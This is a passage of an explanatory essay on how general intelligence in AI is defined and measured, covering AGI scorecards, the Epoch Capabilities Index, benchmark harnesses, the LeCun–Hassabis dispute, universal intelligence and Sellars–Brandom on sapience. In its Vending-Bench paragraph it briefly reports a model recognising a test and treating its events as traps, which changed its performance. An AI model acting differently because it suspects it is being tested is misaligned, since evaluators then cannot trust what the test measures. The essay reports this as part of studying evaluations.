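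The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so one very low score greatly lowers the result. For A, it is the cube root of 81,000 (90 × 90 × 10), or about 43. In the last row, the other two abilities have a weight of 20% each. If the third ability's weight increases and the other two share the rest equally, A has the higher weighted average until that weight reaches 37.5%.

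Each formula suits a different purpose. An employer who can choose which jobs to give A will pick the ones it does well, so its score of 10 will hardly matter. But suppose a job has three steps that each need a different ability, and each score is the percentage chance of completing that step, independent of the others. A will then finish about 8% of such jobs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) and B about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

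Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores, yet they compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power. That comparison supports using the lowest score or the geometric mean instead, and either would give GPT-5 a score of 0 rather than 57 because of its memory. Reynolds (2025) similarly objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories would still get 9 points towards AGI from its speed.

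"A Definition of AGI" concedes most of this. It calls its weights one of many reasonable choices and grants that a system with 90 points but no lasting memory would have a kind of amnesia. It therefore advises reporting the whole profile along with the total. It also warns that developers can use a strength to hide a weakness. For example, today's models can take in a very long text at once, so a developer can resend a project's entire history with every request. This looks like memory, but it takes a lot of computation and breaks down when the work lasts for weeks.

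### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a better formula would not solve the problem, because no fact determines which weights are right. Even a scheme that penalised severe weaknesses, as the geometric mean does, would have equally plausible alternatives that gave very different results.

They don't think taking humans as the standard helps. They ask why the standard for AGI isn't apes, which presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling. A list based on humans favours what our species finds easy, such as learning a language, over what it finds hard, such as abstract logic or keeping many items in mind. This objection applies directly to Hendrycks and colleagues, although they could answer that they set out to define human-level AI and never claimed to measure intelligence as such.

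Chilson and Schwitzgebel would replace the ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence with a contrast between familiar and strange intelligence. Familiar intelligence is intelligence like ours. It comes in degrees, so a dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. A system is outwardly familiar if it behaves as people do and inwardly familiar if it also works as people do. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, tests only outward familiarity. AI systems have a different structure and history from any animal, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect their strengths and weaknesses to form patterns that look odd to us. They expect this to continue as the systems improve, with no intermediate stage at which AI has roughly the human mix of abilities.

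Their main example of a surprising error comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Changing a picture in ways people can't see may lead a classifier to give it an absurd label. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers were responding consistently to features that humans do not notice. Critics had taken such mistakes as proof that the programs had never learned the concepts, but the mistakes came from an unfamiliar way of sorting pictures that usually works well.

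Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally wary of generalizing from surprising successes. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that doesn't show they have a humanlike range of abilities.

### What a total can still predict

A scale can be useful without being the only correct one. No fact determines how much chemistry should count relative to history in a school-leaver's average grade, but the average may still be a good predictor of how the student will do at university.

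The more strongly the abilities correlate, the less the weights matter. Suppose three abilities vary equally across AI systems. One assessor gives the first ability 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, while another gives the third ability 80% and the others 10% each. If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.8, the two assessors' totals will correlate at 0.89, and the assessors will rank most systems similarly. If the abilities are uncorrelated, the totals will correlate at only 0.26.

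Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for this reply, because they claim only that a single scale loses a huge amount of information *to the extent that* the correlations are weak. Their warning against relying on a single scale therefore depends on how scores correlate across actual AI systems, although their argument that no scale is uniquely correct does not. Whether we can infer a system's other abilities from a single test also depends on these correlations. If earlier language models that did well on a test also did well elsewhere, the test may be a good guide to the next language model, even if it is a poor guide to an entirely new kind of machine.

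### One factor across models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) remarks that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to research on testing it in humans. A few studies have connected the two. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, who later led DeepMind's work on its list of faculties, analysed language models' scores with Andrew Conway, who co-developed process overlap theory, and others. They found that reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, taken as three separate factors, described the scores better than a single factor did. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a positive manifold and a strong general factor in a much larger set of models, but asked whether the factor reflected intelligence or just knowledge and skill the models had acquired. Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that a few components accounted for most of the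 differences between models on standard benchmarks, the sets of problems on which developers compare AI systems.

The research organisation Epoch AI now condenses benchmark scores into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, is item response theory, which psychologists use to score tests whose questions differ in difficulty. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

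expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and k is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If D is 150 and k is 0.2, a model at 160 should score 88% and one at 140 should score 12%. If k is 0.05, the same models should score 62% and 38%. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the available results, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as each has scores on at least four.

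The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's table, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, with a 90% confidence interval from 159 to 166. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. More recently, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reported 173.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169.8 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in second place.

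Epoch AI likens its index to an IQ test and describes it as capturing "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". But the formula assumes that each model has a single capability, so the index's existence is not evidence for a common factor, just as finding *g* in tests that already correlate is not evidence for a general capacity. The relevant evidence is how well the curves fit and whether the deviations from them form a pattern.

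Some of the deviations form a pattern. In 2025 Epoch AI found a second component behind the general one, which distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. It called this component "Claudiness", after the models that showed it most. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In its example, a model scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, a gap equal to about four months of progress at the recent rate.

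A common factor across models need not come from a general capacity inside any of them. Models differ enormously in scale, meaning the size of the network and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies, one of them Ilić and Gignac's, in which models' capabilities correlated highly with the computing power used in training. Epoch AI's table shows the effect of size within a single family, Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in six sizes in September 2024. The index values rise with each step up in size, from 87 for the smallest version, which has half a billion adjustable numbers in its network, to 119 for the largest, which has 32 billion.

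Mixing models of different sizes can create a positive manifold even if their abilities are otherwise unrelated. Suppose a model's score on each of two abilities is the sum of a contribution from scale and an independent contribution from the data chosen for that ability. If scale has a variance of 4 across the models and each independent contribution has a variance of 1, the two scores correlate at 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Among models of similar size, where scale has a variance of 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. So the strength of the common factor depends partly on which models the researchers include.

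Shared data can have the same effect. Developers train their models on much the same public text, and skills that benefit from the same text will improve together even if they have nothing else in common. Developers also tune their models for the same well-known benchmarks, and Epoch AI admits that this leads it to overestimate some models.

Models with unusual training data fit the pattern less well. Two models of nearly the same size, DeepSeek Coder 33B and Yi-34B, came out on the same day in November 2023. DeepSeek Coder specialises in programming and has an index value of 96, while Yi, a general-purpose model, has 117. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its own field.

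None of this rules out a general capacity. Greater scale might improve one capacity that all the skills draw on, or it might improve thousands of separate skills at once, and either would produce the same correlations. As with human abilities, experiments could help decide between these explanations. They are much easier to do on networks than on people, because researchers can switch off part of a network and see which skills get worse.

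### Uneven profiles

Even if models' scores share a perfect common factor, each model's abilities can be very uneven, because correlations ignore averages. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on proofs and 10, 20 and 30 on pictures. The two sets of scores correlate at 1, although every model is 60 points worse at pictures. If a typical person scores 20 on proofs and 95 on pictures, all three models are far above the human level on proofs and far below it on pictures. The poor results on *BabyVision* therefore don't conflict with Epoch AI's index, and a high index value doesn't show that a model has a humanlike mix of abilities.

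On their own, raw benchmark scores don't show a model's strengths and weaknesses, because some benchmarks are harder than others. According to thezvi, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 7.2% on a benchmark of legal work, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only 8.6%, so the low score may mainly reflect a hard test. Identifying a weakness requires a comparison, such as with the scores of people or other models on the same tasks.

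The leading models of late 2026 have somewhat different strengths. The figures below come from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a column because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| Benchmark | Claude Fable/Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
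| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |

The models rank in the same order on programming and science, as we would expect if a common factor underlay both abilities, but Gemini moves from last to first on business workflows. The gap is wider on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, where Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, Astra 29.8% and the earlier Fable 5.1 27.6%. Fable 5.2 more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on that test, but by thezvi's figures it scored slightly lower than Fable 5.1 on ProgramBench, at 85.6% against 87.6%.

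GPT-6 Astra improved just as unevenly over its predecessor. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reports that the rate of hallucination (confident false answers) fell from 92% to 51% on a knowledge test, while accuracy rose only modestly. On long office assignments, Astra's analysis improved but its presentation got worse.

Some apparent weaknesses may have nothing to do with ability. Fable 5.2 did badly on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs, which created the test, found that the model struggled with memory and paid 40% more for its stock. But the model had also recognised the test and suspected that customers' complaints and suppliers' bankruptcies were traps, and a person with the same suspicions might run the business badly too.

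### How the set-up changes the score

A benchmark score also depends on how testers run and score the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* attributes the score to the model, its settings, the scoring rule and the harness, which is the software that presents the problems, provides tools and carries out the model's actions. The author bets that small changes to these would completely rearrange the top five on most benchmarks.

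The scoring rule alone can make a large difference. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of using a computer, thezvi gives Fable 5.2 89% with partial credit but 55% under strict marking. Two models' totals may also cover different tasks. OpenAI claims that its newer GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI's figure covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers 113, because the leaderboard left out nine on which a fallback model was used.

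ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC puzzles, places a player in small game-like worlds without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 62.7% with the organisation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model reached 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter". Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that this adapter was OpenAI's own harness, and that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

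The harness also affects which model comes first. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness, 16 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. With the providers' own harnesses, Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, slightly behind GPT-6 Astra. thezvi gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 98.6% instead of 99.9%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports a perfect score for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and users' complaints about its failures. Unless that score came from the Standard harness, it barely improves on GPT-6 Astra's.

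Which of GPT-6 Astra's scores measures its ability depends on what counts as part of the system. A player of these games has to remember what it has already tried, and OpenAI's harness helps by managing what the model keeps in view. Someone who counts the harness as part of the system can say that the system nearly always succeeds. Someone assessing the model alone can reply that the harness makes up for poor memory, much as a long text window does. But the Standard harness also allows notes, so neither score measures what the model can do unaided, and people aren't considered less intelligent for working from notes. If ARC-AGI-3 were one of ten equally weighted abilities in an AGI score, GPT-6 Astra would get either 6 or 10 points for it, depending on which result was used.

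## Whether human intelligence is general

AGI scorecards use an educated adult, or a representative sample of people, as the standard for general intelligence. Yann LeCun objects that human intelligence isn't general. In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" because human intelligence is quite specialised. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast episode published on 15 December 2025, he said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that our sense of being general is an illusion.

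Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it learns from. But he called brains "extremely general", arguing that a system with their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

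LeCun and three co-authors answered in February with *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and take Hassabis's "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn any computable task. They argue that humans have neither ability.

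### The case against human generality

People usually call humans general either because an average adult can do many different things, such as plan a journey, climb stairs and think about abstract questions, or because humans as a species can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because people who give them measure generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed for survival, so we wrongly think those skills are simple. This is close to what Negarestani calls parochialism, mistaking local features of human minds for features of mind as such. The circularity objection works against anyone who defines generality as the range of human abilities, but not against someone who compares how many things humans and other animals can learn.

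Chess is their main example. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player in history, but he loses to programs that are not particularly hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess. LeCun's explanation is that we lack the memory and speed to search enough possible moves.

That is true, but it concerns how well humans play, and generality is about how many things an agent can do. A decathlete would lose nearly every event to a specialist and still be the better all-round athlete. Hassabis answered that humans are remarkable for having invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

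Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots. We don't notice failing at kinds of tasks that nobody has thought of. This is a good reason not to trust the feeling, but people have found some of their blind spots by reasoning and experiment. Bats can navigate by echoes much better than we can, for example, but we have built sonar and worked out how bats do it.

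Their last argument is that there are so many possible problems that a finite mind can handle only a tiny fraction of them. Suppose a doctor's rule gives a yes or no for every combination of 20 yes/no symptoms. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A learner with a million bits of memory can be in at most 2^1,000,000 states, so it can represent at most one in every 2^48,576 of the rules. Doubling its memory would be enough for 20 symptoms, but adding one more symptom would double the number of combinations and put most rules out of reach again.

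Almost none of these rules would help a doctor, though. In nearly all of them the verdicts look random, so knowing the right answer for one patient doesn't help with the next, and any mind could learn the rule only by memorising it case by case. By this measure a human and a worm are about equally narrow, since both can handle practically none of the possible problems. This suggests that the measure leaves out what people want to know when they ask whether humans are general.

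The paper adds that a system with finite energy must neglect each task if it spreads itself over infinitely many. But a system that can learn any task doesn't have to learn them all, just as a child who could learn any language usually learns one or two. Skills also overlap. Reading, for example, is useful in both law and chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, but point out that tasks may also compete for a network's capacity and worsen its performance. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as an example of what specialisation can achieve, and say that the same AI should not also fold our laundry. If mathematicians come to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced, Claude's part in it will be evidence for what general systems can achieve, because Claude is a general-purpose language model. A specialised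 system might still have done the same work with less computation, and Goldfeder and colleagues would add that broad models often contain specialised parts.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorems, which they summarise as saying that no single learning method works best for every problem. The simplest version concerns three points that each have a yes/no label, such as whether it rains on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. A learner sees the weather on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday's. One learner always expects Wednesday to be like Tuesday, and another always expects the opposite.

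| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | Rain | Right | Wrong |
| Rain | Rain | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Rain | Dry | Rain | Wrong | Right |
| Rain | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Rain | Rain | Right | Wrong |
| Dry | Rain | Dry | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Rain | Wrong | Right |
| Dry | Dry | Dry | Right | Wrong |

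Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and a cleverer one could not do better, because whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, Wednesday is wet in one of the two remaining cases and dry in the other. Any prediction is therefore right in exactly one of them. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the general result. If every labelling is equally likely, every learner's expected error on unseen points is (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of possible labels, so the error is one half for two labels and nine tenths for ten.

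The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, so the past is no guide to the future. Real weather has patterns. If it stays the same from one day to the next 70% of the time, the first learner is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. A learner therefore needs some built-in expectation that suits its world, and no learner, human or artificial, can do better than chance across all logically possible worlds.

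One learner may still work in many fields, because the same expectation may suit them all. The usual candidate is a preference for simple explanations. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) measures the complexity of a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and reports that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning when the data are simple in this sense. A million alternating zeros and ones are simple because a very short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly isn't. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of zeros and ones can be shortened by more than ten digits, but everyday data such as text and photographs can be compressed a great deal. An average over all possible strings is therefore a poor guide to the data that people and AI systems learn from.

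So the theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything, but Hassabis never claimed that humans were. How general humans are depends on how well our built-in expectations suit the problems that arise. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that these expectations may suit throwing a stone much better than statistics with thousands of variables, but that needs to be tested by experiment.

### Universal intelligence

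Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without taking humans as the standard. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure turns this into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), taken over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, described by what it would do after any possible history, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. For example, in one of the paper's games, two coins are tossed each round and the player wins them by guessing the number of heads. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that always guesses one head is right half the time if the coins are fair, so it scores 0.5.

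K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all have the same positive weight in a finite total.

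The reward term also requires a choice about how to weigh early rewards against late ones, and that choice can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another earns 0.2 per round for 80 rounds as it explores, and 1.0 per round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but trails by 900 to 936 after 1,000.

The definition doesn't list specific mental abilities. Legg and Hutter regard planning, reasoning and learning as capacities that usually produce success, and they allow that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce it too. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the definition "non-anthropocentric" but add that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. No program can compute K for every environment, so the score can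 only be approximated. Legg and Hutter defend the weighting of environments with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but approves of the focus on decisions in many environments.

A deeper difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In theory, choosing a language means choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a market. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market, and agent B scores 0.5 and 0.9. If describing the maze takes 3 bits on one machine and describing the market takes 5, but on another machine they take 5 and 3, the two machines give different rankings of the agents.

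| | Maze 3 bits, market 5 bits | Maze 5 bits, market 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Agent B | 0.091 | 0.128 |

The choice of machine matters less for a system that only makes predictions, because switching machines changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount and so adds only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent that acts has no similar guarantee. They constructed a machine on which a very short program describes a world where any departure from one fixed routine brings zero reward for ever. An agent that considers this world likely will stick to the routine as long as its prospects are tolerable, so it will never find out that departing from the routine would not have this consequence.

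The same construction undermines the intelligence scores. With a suitable machine, any computable way of behaving, even pressing the same button forever, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, has the highest possible score on its own machine but can score close to the minimum on a different one. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

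These machines are contrived, and agents might rank much the same on any machine that a researcher would actually choose, but nobody has found a way to say which machines are natural. One could require a machine that needs only a short program to imitate some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine. Researchers would probably choose one on which the things that seem simple to them have short programs. The measure doesn't refer to human abilities, but it still depends on a choice about which environments count as simpler. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point that no fact settles how much each ability should count therefore applies to this definition too.

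### The brain as a Turing machine

Hassabis describes both the human brain and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can carry out any computation that any computer can. If his description is right, the design of brains and these models doesn't by itself rule out any computable task. This argument doesn't need a measure of intelligence.

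This is a weak sense of generality, since a home computer from the 1980s is also an approximate Turing machine. With unlimited memory and time, it could run any program a modern data centre can, so by this standard it would be as general as a brain. Being able to run a program also doesn't imply being able to find it. The man in Searle's Chinese Room could carry out any program by hand if given the rules and enough paper, but he might never be able to write the rules himself.

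Time and memory also greatly limit what a computer can do. Opening a lock with 100 switches and only one correct setting is a computable problem, because a very short program could try every setting. But a machine checking a billion billion settings per second would need about 40,000 years to get through them all. Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, its limited memory, time and attention determine what it can learn in practice.

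*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* develops the argument by explaining how a finite mind could cope with so much. People group details into larger units and reason about the units. A chess player thinks of a series of moves as one strategy, and an economist thinks of thousands of traders as a market. The essay argues that people with pen and paper can apply this method to any system, so the remaining limits are only quantitative.

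This argument is more persuasive than Turing completeness alone, because it describes something people do and other animals do much less. It also fits the answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, since grouping works when the world has regularities that allow a short description. But it doesn't establish the essay's conclusion that general intelligence is all or nothing, in the way that a computer either is or isn't universal. Minds can differ in how many levels of grouping they manage and how long they need to find a useful one. These differences are quantitative, but they can be as large as the difference between a minute and 40,000 years.

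### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, takes a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from what it has met before. Suppose two programs reach the same skill level at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. The first learned more efficiently, unless its designers had given it the strategy for a nearly identical game.

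Generality on this view is relative to a scope. Humans can learn a very wide range of tasks efficiently, but not all possible tasks, so Chollet calls human cognition general only "in a limited sense". Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but it doesn't seem to be one. A general hospital treats most illnesses and provides no services outside medicine, yet people don't consider its name contradictory. The important questions are how wide the scope is and who chooses it.

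Goldfeder and colleagues propose dropping the word "general" and aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to outperform humans at anything they can do, and learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They favour systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of the world for planning, but they don't commit to one design.

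They argue that a good target for AI research must be achievable, consistent and measurable, and that definitions of AGI fail on at least one count. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it counts an educated adult as general. Legg and Hutter's requires strong performance in all computable environments, which is impossible with finite resources. OpenAI's involves testing systems on an ever-growing list of jobs, so nobody could complete the assessment.

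SAI has the advantage of measuring how fast a system can learn. A test of a fixed list of skills can't show whether a system could quickly learn a skill that isn't on the list. But SAI still takes the range of human tasks as its minimum, and tasks beyond that range must have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave for others to define. If one system learns languages faster and another learns carpentry faster, someone also has to decide which kind of learning matters more.

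Speed is also a poorer measure than Chollet's efficiency, because a system that had practised thousands of similar tasks might learn a new one very quickly without being good at learning. It is also unclear whether SAI avoids generality, since a system that could learn to beat humans at everything they do would be general by most people's standards, even if it became a specialist each time it learned something. LeCun and Hassabis thus agree more than they appear to in their exchange. Both care about the ability to learn new tasks, and much of their disagreement is about whether to call that ability general.

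### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argues that humans are general by comparing them with other animals, rather than by defining generality as what humans can do. Chimpanzees are our close relatives and have brains about a third the size of ours, but humans can learn far more kinds of things. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct. Humans have neither instinct, but they can study hives and dams and design structures that combine the two. They have also sent probes to other planets, although they did not evolve specifically for space travel. Yudkowsky infers that some set of differences between human and chimpanzee brains allows humans to learn a great variety of subjects, and he calls this ability general intelligence.

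His argument does not require humans to be good at everything. He points out that if someone scrambles a long random string with a secure code and stores the original in a tiny program, the program can output the original, which no physically possible mind could work out from the scrambled version. It would be silly to conclude from this that human learning is nothing special. Carlsen's losses to chess programs are a less extreme case.

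Yudkowsky also distinguishes general intelligence from *g*, because what separates humans from chimpanzees need not be what separates one person from another. Similarly, someone trying to build the first aeroplane would want to know how birds stay in the air, and would learn little from statistics on why some pigeons fly faster than others. He adds that general intelligence need not come with human-level performance, since a mind could be weaker than ours overall and still learn a wider range of subjects than a chimpanzee can.

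Yudkowsky argues that one set of differences can help with so many subjects because the subjects have more in common than they appear to. Sailing a ship and forging a sword, for example, both involve breaking a plan into steps and correcting movements as they happen, so an improvement in how the brain handles either process would help with both jobs. He suggests that people tend to overlook this shared work because they notice differences between ships and swords more easily than similarities in how the brain deals with them.

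The comparison with chimpanzees is strong evidence that humans are unusually general, and it partly avoids the charge of circularity. Humans have learned to do much of what bees and beavers do, but bees and beavers have learned almost nothing of what humans do, so humans have the wider range under almost any weighting of tasks. This counts tools as part of human ability. Without sonar, for example, humans are much worse than bats at navigating by echoes.

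The evidence is weaker on whether general intelligence is one thing. Yudkowsky himself speaks of a set of factors, which might include new mental processes, improvements to old ones and a larger brain. No individual could invent writing, metalworking and calculus from scratch, and humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached their modern size. Part of the gap between humans and chimpanzees must therefore come from knowledge people inherit from one another. But chimpanzees brought up in human homes have not learned what human children learn there, so humans must also start with some ability of their own. It could be a general ability to solve problems, or something narrower, such as a talent for language and imitation, which gives each person access to what others have worked out.

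## Sapience and sentience

Rationalist philosophers think language does far more than give people access to what others have worked out. In their view, it also makes possible a kind of thinking in which people make claims, give reasons and answer for what they say. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not do this at all, even badly. Rationalists call this capacity sapience and contrast it with sentience.

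Both words cause confusion. For the rationalists, sapience is the capacity to use concepts, which includes being answerable for how one uses them. Others use the word more loosely. A list in Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) equates sapience with high intelligence, a definition that might cover a system that plans excellent delivery routes but cannot say why any of them is good.

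Writers on the ethics of animals and AI use "sentience" for felt experience, such as pain, warmth or the taste of coffee. Some of them reserve it for experiences that feel good or bad. Philosophers who follow Wilfrid Sellars use it instead for sensory awareness and reliable responsiveness, which a cat shows when it wakes up and notices a bird. Negarestani (2014) uses the word in the Sellarsian sense in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, where he writes that reason can "functionally convert sentience to sapience". He adds that rational agency need not be biological.

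| | Responds reliably | Has felt experience | Uses concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Almost certainly not | No |
| Parrot | Yes | Very probably | No, according to the rationalists |
| Newborn baby | Yes | Very probably | Not yet |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Robert Brandom accepts that a parrot is sentient and a thermostat isn't. But he thinks the difference doesn't matter for explaining what knowledge is, because neither knows anything in the sense that interests him.

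### What the parrot lacks

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and the parrot becomes as accurate as a person. Brandom says the parrot and the person share a "reliable differential responsive disposition", meaning both respond to red things in one way and to other things in another. Iron also has such a disposition, since it rusts in some surroundings and not in others.

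The person also knows what follows from the claim and what would count for or against it. If the thing is red, it is coloured and it is not green, and showing that it is scarlet is enough to show that it is red. The parrot makes none of these connections. We can draw conclusions from its squawk, just as we can from the needle on a fuel gauge, but the parrot can't, so Brandom concludes that the squawk means nothing to the parrot.

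The argument goes back to *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), in which Sellars asked when the words "This is green" express knowledge. He rejected the "thermometer view", on which it is enough that the speaker reliably says them in front of green things in normal light, because a thermometer gives reliable readings without knowing the temperature. He set two further conditions. The report must have authority, meaning that other people can infer from it that something green is there. The speaker must also recognise that authority, so she has to know that her saying "green" in these conditions is a sign of green things. For that she needs the concepts of green and of saying something, and some idea of what conditions are normal for seeing. So nobody can know by looking that one thing is green without knowing many other things as well.

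This seems to make learning impossible, because a child who needs to know how reliable she is before she can observe anything has no observations from which to find out. Sellars answered that a child begins by making the right noises in the right situations, without yet knowing anything. Once she has learned enough, she can remember that things she saw earlier were green, although she did not know it at the time. He warned against picturing the learner as an adult in "a strange forest on a dark night", who already knows what trees and paths are and only has to make them out.

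Sellars concluded that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair". He did not deny that there are sensations without language, so on his view a dog with a thorn in its paw can still feel pain. He even allowed that people may need sensations of red to connect the word "red" with red things. But he distinguished having such a sensation from being aware of something *as red*, which means placing the claim that it is red among other claims that it supports or rules out. He called this network of claims and justifications the space of reasons.

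No language could therefore consist only of observation reports. Brandom points out that a cry of "red" from which nothing followed would not be a report, however accurate it was. Reporting and inferring have the same constitutive unity as batting and pitching, since each needs the other to be what it is. Brandom also addresses the separate question of whether simpler abilities could still add up to the whole.

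### Keeping score

Brandom explains what it is to make a claim in terms of commitment and entitlement. A speaker who claims something takes on a commitment, much as someone does by promising, and is entitled to it if she has good enough grounds. Everyone in a conversation keeps track of what the others are committed to and whether they are entitled to it. Brandom calls this "normative scorekeeping", according to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which applies his theory to language models.

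In an example from Sellars, John sells ties and can tell green from blue in daylight. Then he installs electric lamps, which make some blue ties look green. Under the lamps, he tells a customer that a tie is green, and a colleague reminds him what the lamps do. John replies that the tie at least looks green, then carries it to the door, where he sees that it is blue.

| What happens | What John is committed to | Is he entitled to it? |
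|---|---|---|
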